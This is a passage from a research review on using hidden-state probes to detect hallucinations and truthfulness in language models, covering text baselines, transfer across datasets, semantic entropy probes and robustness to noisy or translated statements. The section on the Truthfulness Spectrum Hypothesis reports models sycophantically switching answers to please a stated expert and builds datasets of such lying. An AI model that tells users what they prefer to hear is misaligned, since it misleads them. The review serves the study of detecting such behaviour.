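| RAGTruth | Not given | 0.47 | 0.46 |

On HaluEval, text similarity alone reached 0.98. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports an AUROC of 98.4% on the same benchmark for a method that uses Mistral-7B's hidden states. Without a text baseline, it is hard to tell whether that score comes from detecting internal signs of error.

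The similarity score relies on the reference answer, which a real text-only classifier would not have. The 0.98 therefore shows that HaluEval's false answers are worded differently from the correct ones, but not that a classifier could recognise them by wording alone. SAPLMA did not benefit from this difference and scored 0.54, while a simple probe on averaged hidden states from several layers reached 0.95. Perhaps the wording cue is weak at the last token, which SAPLMA uses.

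Better evidence comes from repeating the HaluEval test with answers the model wrote itself, which lowered DRIFT's AUROC from 0.96 to 0.62. The labels changed along with the answers, so wording may not explain the whole drop, but the original score clearly depended on the prepared answers.

Several of the audit's other conclusions conflict with its own tables:

- Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method on RAGTruth falls between 0.43 and 0.57. Their main table includes a 0.78, for a method based on how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, and a 0.39. If the 0.78 is right, one method does work on the dataset they call unsolved.
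- They describe HaluBench as free of text cues and put the similarity score at about 0.50 in a figure. The main table gives 0.77, which reduces DRIFT's lead from about 0.41 to 0.14.
- DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu in the main table and 0.89 in the table that checks high scores.
- They classify TruthfulQA as a dataset of prepared answers in one place and as free generation in another.

These conflicts make the audit unreliable as a ranking of methods, but the HaluEval repeat is still a good reason to test any probe trained on prepared answers on the model's own answers.

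### Text classifiers in familiar and unfamiliar data

Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison for their detector, BEATRICE, by training text-only classifiers on the same data, with the question, the answer and any supporting passage as input. The strongest was a fine-tuned e5-base, a text encoder with 110 million parameters. As in the earlier BEATRICE results, the last three columns of the table show transfer. SAPLMA here uses the average of the tokens' hidden states.

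| Classifier | Multi-fact questions | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From memory:* TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.785 | 0.774 | 0.676 | 0.643 |
| Fine-tuned e5-base | 0.831 | 0.849 | 0.771 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | 0.876 | 0.758 | 0.917 |
| SAPLMA | 0.795 | 0.889 | 0.785 | 0.843 |
| BEATRICE | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| *With a passage:* TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.807 |
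| Fine-tuned e5-base | 0.900 | 0.814 | 0.620 | 0.637 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.751 | 0.561 | 0.836 |
| SAPLMA | 0.892 | 0.924 | 0.847 | 0.883 |
| BEATRICE | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |

On in-domain multi-fact questions, the fine-tuned encoder beat SAPLMA in both settings and came within 0.008 of BEATRICE when the model answered from memory. Under transfer, SAPLMA beat the encoder in all six comparisons, by 0.014 to 0.246. An in-domain test of SAPLMA alone would have missed this benefit of access to internal representations.

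The encoder did worst on questions with a passage, where it scored below even the word-count classifier on all three new datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to a link, present only in the training data, between the form of an answer and its correctness. The size of BEATRICE's lead also depends on the text baseline. On Natural Questions from memory, it was 0.138 over the word-count classifier but 0.043 over the encoder.

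Semantic entropy beat BEATRICE on TriviaQA when the model answered from memory. The model got 71% of these questions right, and its repeated answers agreed with each other mostly when they were correct. On Natural Questions with a passage, semantic entropy was little better than guessing. There, 45% of the wrong answers appeared word for word in the passage, and the model may copy the same error every time, which makes agreement between samples less informative. With Gemma 4, a second model, sampling methods performed at or below chance in most tests because the model often repeated the same refusal or wrong answer.

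The probes might do well because their hidden states come from Qwen3.5-9B, which is far larger than e5-base and probably encodes many more facts. The comparison does not rule out this explanation, which could apply whether or not Qwen3.5-9B also wrote the answer.

### Hidden states from another model

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) distinguishes information about the question, which any model could extract, from information about the state of the answering model. Only the latter could count as self-knowledge. Researchers can test which kind a classifier uses by predicting one model's mistakes from another model's hidden states.

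Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes on the question's last token to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On TriviaQA, using the model's own states instead of the best alternative changed the average AUROC by +0.018 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.000 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.010 for two Qwen models. In mathematics, the model's own states gave no advantage.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for fine-tuned models. Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama did. When neither model was given the answers, they were about equally good, so the stronger model's advantage seems to come from checking answers.

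Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models obscured a real advantage for probes trained on a model's own states. Two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that detects one model's success will usually predict the other's. They therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On TriviaQA, probes on the model's own states then scored 0.015 to 0.034 higher, but on mathematics they still had no advantage.

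They interpret this as privileged knowledge of facts, but the evidence is weak. Their reported percentages imply that a model's own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these TriviaQA questions. The selection also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. Whenever the other model would succeed, the target model fails, so information about the other model's success is misleading about the target's. The target model's own probe could score higher for that reason even if it predicted the target model's correctness poorly.

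### Question difficulty

Another way to remove information about the question is to compare different answers to it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* did this with logic problems. Its probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Across questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities, 0.641 for TF-IDF and 0.770 for a fine-tuned encoder. When the label came from the first final answer in the text instead of the last, the encoder's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

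On a second set of 1,164 questions, the baseline combined token probabilities with simple measures of difficulty, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps. It reached 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. Adding the probe to the baseline gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement included zero (−0.006 to 0.109).

In 73 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe ranked the correct one higher 74% of the time, so it was detecting more than the question's difficulty. But a TF-IDF classifier did so 75% of the time using the same 48 tokens. Both seemed to detect signs that the model was about to settle on an answer too early. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe ranked the correct answer higher 76% of the time when the incorrect answer came sooner in the text, and only 52% of the time otherwise.

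The benefit of hidden states can also vary greatly between models. Kazei compared probes with the best of four classifiers based on the question. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher on Kazei's own questions and 4.4 points higher on PopQA. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 24.9 points higher on PopQA and about 21 points higher on TriviaQA. Model size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B but gained only 5.8 points on PopQA.

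Llama's gain is the largest among these comparisons, but the baselines were word counts and simple question features. A probe on another model might also detect which people and places are obscure, and so predict many of the same errors. Success at predicting refusals is easier to attribute to the model's own state. Before the model generated its first token, the probe distinguished coming refusals from wrong answers better than the best text baseline did, by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen, the probe's direction corresponded to the word "As", which opens nearly all of Qwen's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff...").

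### Do scores on prepared answers survive?

Lee and colleagues' AUROC of 0.952 on prepared correct and incorrect answers could reflect knowledge of the subject, differences in wording or both. The controlled experiments suggest that only part of such a score usually remains after controlling for wording, and that how much remains depends largely on how researchers produced the wrong answers.

HaluEval is a poor test of whether a classifier detects more than wording, with DRIFT falling to 0.62 on the model's own answers. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA's AUROC ranged from 0.634 to 0.874 across twelve models, but its lead over text similarity was only 0.06 for Llama-3.3-70B. The role-swapped logic conclusions are a better test because the valid and invalid versions use the same words, so the probe needs the premises to tell them apart. Marks and Tegmark's balanced city sentences also leave little room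 for wording cues.

A quick first check is to train a classifier on the answers without their questions. An answer like "Hartford" is neither true nor false until we know the question, so a high score on bare answers would suggest a difference in how people or software wrote the true and false answers.

### Baselines a probe has to beat

A probe that filters out errors is useful if it beats simpler methods on the data it will be used on, but showing that it detects a model's internal knowledge requires ruling out more alternative explanations.

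| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Length, format, completeness and refusal phrases | The answer's appearance reveals the label |
| Topic, date and difficulty of the question | The probe recognises hard questions |
| Answer without its question or premises | Wrong answers sound implausible or have a different style |
| Fine-tuned text encoder | The text contains enough information |
| YES–NO gap or P(True), token probabilities and agreement between samples | The model's outputs already express the information |
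| Probe on another capable model | Any good reader could predict the error |

The first five baselines help determine whether hidden states add information beyond the text and the output. Only a comparison with another model can support the further claim that a model has special access to whether its own answers are correct. Villuri and colleagues ran most of these checks on their logic problems but did not fine-tune an encoder. Their probe on Phi did better than the one on Qwen.

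All the classifiers need the same trustworthy labels and splits, with all answers to a question on the same side of the split. Output scores need a fitted threshold if the comparison uses accuracy. The transfer results for e5-base show why each baseline also needs a test on new data.

A probe that doesn't beat a baseline on its own can still add useful information, so researchers should also test whether adding hidden states improves the baseline. The two are easy to combine incorrectly. Earlier versions of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* used principal component analysis to compress 24,576 hidden-state components together with a handful of surface features. In one test, the surface features kept only 0.011% of the weight, so the "combined" classifier was almost the same as the probe alone. The later version compresses only the hidden states and adds the surface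 features afterwards.

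## Transfer tests across datasets and kinds of truth

Azaria and Mitchell tested transfer between six topics, using only short factual sentences. Later studies test transfer between datasets that differ in task, format and what counts as "true".

### Reading a transfer matrix

Researchers usually train one probe on each dataset and score every probe on every dataset. The scores form a matrix with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. This invented example uses AUROC.

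| Trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on sums |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Sums | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The diagonal holds the in-domain scores. The fair way to measure transfer is to compare scores within a column, where the test dataset is the same. On sums, the facts probe scores 0.65 and a probe trained on sums scores 0.70, so training on the wrong dataset lowers the score by 0.05. The rest of the facts probe's fall from 0.95 on facts occurs because sums are harder for any probe to classify. On facts, the sums probe scores 0.35 below the facts probe, so transfer can be good one way and bad the other.

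In a leave-one-out transfer test, the probe trains on every dataset except the one used for testing. This is closer to practical use, where a developer can collect many kinds of labelled data but can't anticipate every question.

### What more than 40 training datasets bought

Orgad and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one question-answering dataset mostly failed on others. Liu, Chen and colleagues asked whether narrow training data caused these failures (*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, 2024). They collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained probes on up to 41, and tested them on eight datasets from three other tasks (short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion). The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads in LLaMA2-7b-chat. The table shows average accuracy on the eight test sets.

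| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| The same, plus the test dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The probe trained on TruthfulQA had 82.3% accuracy on TruthfulQA but almost 28 points less on other datasets, where it did worse than asking the model whether each answer was correct (63.3%). Training on diverse datasets recovered about 15 to 20 of those points. The number of examples mattered much less, since 10 per dataset worked about as well as 800.

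The items were correct and incorrect answers prepared in advance, and GPT-4 wrote many of the incorrect ones. A probe could transfer by recognising GPT-4's style in the training and test data. The three sentence-completion datasets provide a check, because their wrong endings come from the datasets themselves. Difference of means averaged 68% on those three, against 59% for asking the model, so GPT-4's style cannot explain all of the transfer. It may explain much of the last row of the table. More than half of logistic regression's gain from adding the test dataset came from the two summary datasets, and accuracy on one of them rose from 66% to 90%.

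The lead over asking the model also varied. Measured against the better of two output-based baselines, it was 12.8 points for Mistral-7B but only 1.2 points for LLaMA2-13b-chat.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion using answers the models wrote themselves. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, had a language model judge the answers, and trained logistic regression probes on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes transferred among the three factual-recall datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but not to or from the biology and mathematics datasets.

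The cosine similarity between probes' weights, which is 0 for perpendicular directions, was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs. Pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). "Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, because a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

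A second comparison used L1 regularisation, which sets most weights to exactly zero. Most pairs of probes shared fewer than 15% of their remaining components. But when several components carry the same information, L1 regularisation keeps one more or less arbitrarily, so probes that use similar information can still share few components.

Leave-one-out tests give stronger evidence of poor transfer. Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, and AUROC was substantially lower in every domain than when they trained on the target dataset. A mixture of 16 small neural networks did no better than a linear probe. A combination of the six other probes, weighted to suit the target task, still did worse than a probe trained for that task.

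They also measured what this would cost a user who wants to accept at most 30% of wrong answers.

| Method for setting the threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for new tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The cautious method stays below the limit but rejects three quarters of the correct answers. A stricter threshold cannot repair a poor ranking.

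### From simple statements to logic and questions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, instead trained probes on short factual statements. They reported that the probes transferred well to questions and to pairs of statements joined by "and". Transfer to pairs joined by "or" was also good, but weaker on three of the topics. False worked examples in the prompt hardly affected the probes. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, probes trained on plain statements mostly did better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

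Transfer to negated statements depended on the model. Probes on Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics, on Llama-3.1-8B they succeeded on four, and on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct they succeeded on all six. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently, but the choice of layer may also have affected the results. For Llama-3.1-8B, they probed layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the polarity-dependent direction to be as strong as the general truth direction, so probes on a later layer might have transferred better.

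Their standard of success was also low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. A filtering test on TriviaQA better shows the probe's practical value. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 20 answers to each question, and 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, of which 64.1% were correct. These figures imply that it kept 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. The probe did transfer to question answering, but it performed much worse there than probes do on simple statements, where their scores are near perfect.

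The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Azizian and colleagues measured how far a probe falls short of one trained for the task, whereas Bao and colleagues tested whether it beats guessing. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would count as a failure in the first study if a probe trained for the task reached 0.85, but as a success in the second. The studies also used different layers and training data.

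### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran the broadest test so far of different senses of "true". They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example of a true item |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
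| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | A verdict of "not wrong" on telling a jury the correct information |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the claims for every kind of truth except the ethical one. It made the false versions in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong name, so that no single wording cue identifies them.

Two further datasets concern lying. For sycophantic lying, the researchers recorded the model's answer to a science or mathematics question, then asked again with a biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, the new answer counted as a lie. The honest comparison used the same biography and question, but the expert preferred the model's original answer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the main model, switched in 8.5% of cases.

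The other dataset, called expectation-inverted, puts Azaria and Mitchell's statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user now expects falsehoods, so the labels are reversed and true statements count as lies.

In-domain AUROC was above 0.95 for every dataset. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. For example, the probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. On both lying datasets, however, the AUROC of these probes fell to about 0.55. Probes trained on the lying datasets also failed to transfer to the five kinds of truth, where the expectation-inverted probe had an AUROC of about 0.28.

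Because the labels are reversed in the expectation-inverted set, a probe that ranked statements purely by factual truth would have an AUROC near 0 there, while a probe for whether the model was doing what the user expected would have one near 1. The measured AUROC was 0.55, so the instruction must have changed the hidden states enough to make the probe's ranking almost uninformative.

A single probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They conclude that a domain-general truth direction exists but that training on one domain does not find it. However, this joint direction cannot track factual truth alone because of the reversed labels. It has to rank true statements higher after an ordinary request and lower after the request to be dishonest, which is closer to measuring whether a statement complies with the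 prompt.

### Why a covariance-weighted cosine predicts transfer

Azizian and colleagues found only a moderate relation between transfer and the cosine of two probes' weights. Ying and colleagues replaced the plain cosine with one that takes account of the data. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, and a covariance matrix Σ computed from the test set, it is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / ( √(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B) )

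This formula is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores over the test set. Probe A gives hidden state x the score w_A·x, and probe B gives it w_B·x. The covariance of the scores is w_AᵀΣw_B, and their variances are w_AᵀΣw_A and w_BᵀΣw_B.

The plain cosine can badly misjudge how similarly two probes score statements. Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated components with variances of 1 and 0.01, and the probes' weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposite. Weighting each component by its variance gives (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83, because the component on which the probes disagree barely varies and so hardly affects their scores. Variance is also uneven in real hidden states. In the data of Ying and colleagues, most of the variation lay in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions.

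Across pairs of training and test sets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. It also explained at least 95% in simulations with five kinds of artificial data. Ying and colleagues leave the theory to future work, but a short derivation accounts for most of the result.

Assume the test set has equal numbers of true and false items, and that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance S. Let δ be the difference between their means. Then

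Σ = S + δδᵀ/4

Let B be the best linear probe for this test set, so w_B is proportional to S⁻¹δ. Write d_A and d_B for the distance between the class means along each probe's direction, measured in within-class standard deviations. Multiplying out the formula gives

cos_Σ = [ d_A / √(1 + d_A²/4) ] / [ d_B / √(1 + d_B²/4) ]

The AUROC of probe A is Φ(d_A/√2), as in the earlier example of discriminant analysis. For a given test set, d_B is fixed, so the weighted cosine determines d_A and therefore probe A's AUROC. If probe B has an AUROC of 0.99, the values are as follows.

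| Weighted cosine | AUROC of probe A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.99 |

The relation is almost a straight line, which is what Ying and colleagues observed. The close fit is thus mostly a mathematical consequence of having a nearly perfect probe for the test set, and would hold for sentiment or topic as well as truth. The measure also has limited practical use, because computing it requires w_B, and training probe B takes labels from the new domain, which could be used to measure transfer directly.

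Ying and colleagues found plain cosines near zero even for pairs of datasets with almost perfect transfer, which weakens arguments that rest on the plain cosine. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), for instance, compared directions for three question sets in five models, found no cosine above 0.31, and concluded that correctness occupies nearly independent subspaces for different tasks. The finding does not affect the drops in AUROC that Azizian and colleagues measured, because those do not depend on any cosine.

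### The effect of post-training

Developers train a language model to predict text, which gives a base model, and then post-train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Ying and colleagues compared probes in base and post-trained models. They trained the probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and tested them on sycophantic lying.

| Model | AUROC in the base model | AUROC after post-training |
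|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The probes' directions also became less similar. Ying and colleagues suggest this reorganisation may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. The two changes occur together, but the comparison does not test whether either causes the other. In the Qwen models, the drop appeared only with much stronger regularisation, so its size depends partly on how the researchers fitted the probe.

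### No shared direction, or one that training missed

A probe may fail on a new dataset because no direction in the hidden states works for both datasets, or because the probe relied on something specific to its training data even though such a direction exists. A small model shows which experiments can distinguish these cases.

Suppose each task has its own component, along which true and false items differ by an average of 3 in that task and 0 in the others. There may also be a shared component, along which they differ by an average of 1 in every task. Each component has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe is a difference of means. The AUROC formula gives the following values for a test on task B.

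| Training data | Shared component exists | No shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Task B | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Task A | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Tasks A and B together | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 6 other tasks | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 41 other tasks | 0.74 | 0.50 |

A probe trained only on task A transfers poorly even when the shared component exists, because it gives three times as much weight to the component that works only for task A. With more training tasks, the task-specific components average out and the shared one remains. This would explain why Liu, Chen and colleagues got better results by adding datasets but not by adding examples to each. Their 70% accuracy on unseen tasks is some of the best evidence for a shared signal.

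Successful joint training is much weaker evidence of a shared component. The probe trained on A and B together reaches 0.93 without one, by adding two unrelated directions. The joint probe's success in Ying and colleagues' study shows that one direction can classify all their datasets, but not that the model represents them through a common feature. Azizian and colleagues found that adding separately trained probes worked about as well as joint training, as we would expect if the joint direction were such a sum. Their leave-one-out failure is not decisive either, because in the example, training on six tasks still leaves a large gap even when a shared component exists.

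Ying and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by removing directions from the hidden states. They trained a probe on all domains, projected out its direction, trained another on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction classified every domain with at least 85% accuracy. After removing the general directions, they trained probes on single domains. These probes still worked well on their own domain but were near chance on the others.

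They also used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a given label. Erasing the signal for one kind of truth barely changed the in-domain scores for the others, but transfer failed between some pairs and survived between others. They interpret this as a spectrum of directions that predict truth in all domains, some domains or only one. The evidence for shared directions is stronger, because a direction that predicts the labels of only one dataset might instead reflect how Gemini worded that dataset's false claims.

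To test whether the directions affect what a model writes, the researchers ran a steering experiment on Llama 8B. They added each direction to the model's internal computation at layer 15 and asked it factual questions. For every question, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised the gap by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5%. The general direction lowered the gap by 0.07, which reduces the ratio by about 7%.

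Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions are suitable for monitoring a model but less so for changing its behaviour. The effects are small, though, and the test favours directions learned from facts. The general direction also came partly from sycophancy data, and the direction specific to sycophancy reduced the gap even more.

### Training a probe to predict consistency

Semantic entropy may be a better label for probes to learn than correctness, because it depends only on the model and not on facts about the world. It is high when a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore trained probes to predict it in *Semantic Entropy Probes*.

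For each training question, they saved a hidden state from one answer and sampled ten more answers. They grouped the ten by meaning, computed the entropy across the groups and labelled it high or low. They chose the cut-off that minimised the total squared distance between each entropy and the average for its label. For entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.6, for example, it would fall between 0.3 and 1.2. They then trained a logistic regression probe to predict the label from the saved hidden state. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and the finished probe doesn't need extra samples.

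These probes detected wrong answers in-domain about as well as probes trained on correctness. In leave-one-out tests on four question-answering datasets, they outperformed the correctness-trained probes by 2 to 10 AUROC points, depending on the model and answer length. Full semantic entropy remained more accurate.

Kossen and colleagues checked that the probe responds to uncertainty by adding a passage that contained the answer. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had never been trained on questions with passages. On BioASQ, however, a probe could predict entropy well just by detecting yes–no questions, which are common in that dataset and tend to have low entropy because they allow few different answers. The advantage in transfer was also particularly large on BioASQ.

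Semantic entropy probes scored near chance in the later PARALLAX audit, though that audit's tables are unreliable. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) objects to using semantic entropy as the target, because small perturbations of a model can greatly change the probabilities it gives to whole answers. Kossen and colleagues counted samples instead of using those probabilities, but a perturbation would also change which answers the model samples. Even a perfect prediction of semantic entropy would miss every error that the model makes consistently.

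### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

That last problem may affect classifiers trained on correctness too. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict the probability they would give to the correct option of a multiple-choice question before answering it. They added a linear output and fine-tuned the models through small sets of extra weights, so these classifiers are not probes on an unchanged model.

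For a question with M options, they defined

accuracy = probability of the correct option

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the probabilities over the options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation on held-out topics was 0.73. But on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It gave high scores to many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

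The difference seems to come from how close the test questions are to the training data. The held-out arithmetic questions were multiplication by a single digit, and the training set included other multiplication and single-digit addition. The held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, were further from anything in training. The table shows the correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency, averaged over models. A negative number means the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy.

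| Trained on | Tested on | Linear output at the last layer | Linear output at the middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science or medicine | New topics in the same dataset | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Arithmetic | New kind of arithmetic | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| Arithmetic | Science and medicine | −0.14 | −0.07 |

The last layer's output directly determines the answer probabilities, so a classifier there could recover consistency from them. This probably doesn't explain the results, because the link with consistency remained in the middle layers, while the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared. The models also learned to follow consistency first during training. On science and medicine, they later learned the accuracy of individual training questions, but this did not carry over to new topics.

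Yax and colleagues also measured each test question's distance from its 100 nearest training questions. Predictions tended to be closer to consistency for more distant questions, with a correlation of 0.49. Distance therefore explains only about a quarter of the variance, and the correlation was only 0.07 with the middle-layer output. Pooling arithmetic with the other subjects may account for some of the correlation, since the arithmetic questions all resemble each other.

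These results suggest why semantic entropy probes transferred better than probes trained on correctness. If consistency is the part of the signal that generalises, a probe trained directly on it has less opportunity to learn which topics a model is good at. The results also imply that a classifier may do worst on unfamiliar questions that the model answers confidently but incorrectly.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to state its confidence in words and compared two sets of training targets. The first was the model's measured accuracy on each training question. The second used the same values but reassigned them to questions in the order of a hidden-state probe's scores. Training on the reassigned values gave better confidence estimates on new datasets, and the improvement came from questions the model never answered correctly. On training questions with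 a measured accuracy below 5%, the model missed its targets by an average of 0.27 when trained on measured accuracy and 0.14 when trained on the reassigned values. The reassigned values were therefore easier to learn on the questions where low confidence matters most, perhaps because they depend only on information already in the hidden states.

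## Tests with reworded, noisy and translated statements

Testing a probe on another dataset changes both the topic and the form of the text. To separate these effects, researchers keep each claim and change only its form. Some train the probe on the original wording and test it on the altered text. A lower score may then only mean that the probe learned the wrong cue, as happened when probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. Others retrain the probe on the altered text, so a lower score suggests that the hidden states separate true from false less well.

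### Retraining probes on altered text

Haller and colleagues retrained their probes using ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets: Azaria and Mitchell's True-False sentences, and questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, each paired with one candidate answer. They altered the items in five ways.

| Alteration | What it does |
|---|---|
| Typos | Inserts, deletes or replaces 1 to 5 characters at random positions |
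| Punctuation noise | Adds a stray mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters |
| Negation | Negates the sentence and reverses its label |
| Inverted word order | Produces sentences like "Much to learn, you still have" |
| Translation | Translates the item into French or Spanish by machine |

For each altered version of a dataset, the researchers trained and tested a SAPLMA network and a linear probe, and computed P(True) with six worked examples in the prompt. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the altered text was to the model. To check this measure, they counted how often each item's word sequences occur in the public training data of the OLMo models. Versions with higher counts had lower perplexity (correlation −0.69).

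Haller and colleagues plotted each version as one point, with its average perplexity on the horizontal axis and AUROC on the vertical. They fitted a straight line through the points and used its slope, β, to measure robustness. A slope of zero means that unfamiliar wording does not affect AUROC, and a steep negative slope means that AUROC falls quickly as the wording becomes less familiar.

On the original True-False sentences, all three classifiers had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their AUROC fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of about −0.45 for the two probes and −0.64 for P(True). For the SAPLMA network, the slope was similar on TruthfulQA (−0.46), steeper on OpenBookQA (−0.77) and steepest on MMLU (−1.76). The decline was no smaller on the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain it.

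Negation was an exception. It made P(True) worse but did not raise perplexity, and probes trained on negated sentences separated true from false as well as probes did on the originals. The hidden states therefore contained the information, and the earlier failures on negated sentences came from what the probes had learned.

The decline under noise is harder to attribute to the probes, because they were trained on text with the same kind of noise. Haller and colleagues conclude that a model's representation of truth depends on how closely a statement resembles the model's training text. Their design may exaggerate the effect. They chose each probe's layer using the original sentences, so the probe would miss a signal that had moved to another layer. A random typo can also change the claim itself, for example by altering a digit in an atomic number.

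### Reading the slopes

The table gives slopes for seven of the ten models.

| Model | SAPLMA, True-False | SAPLMA, MMLU | P(True), True-False | P(True), MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | +0.29 | −0.08 | +0.45 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | +0.08 | −0.19 | +0.04 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.68 | −1.66 | −0.70 | −1.46 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −1.20 | −0.70 | −1.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 | −1.30 | −0.71 | −1.76 |
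| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −1.76 | −0.64 | −1.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −5.30 | −0.37 | −0.92 |

Model size has no consistent effect. The largest Llama model has by far the steepest slopes for the SAPLMA network but the shallowest of the Llama models for P(True). The larger OLMo-2 model does slightly better than the smaller one.

The 70B result may come partly from the choice of layers. Haller and colleagues tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. These span the second half of an 8B model with 32 layers. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so they tried none between layer 28 and the eighth from last, which leaves out the middle layers where probes usually work best.

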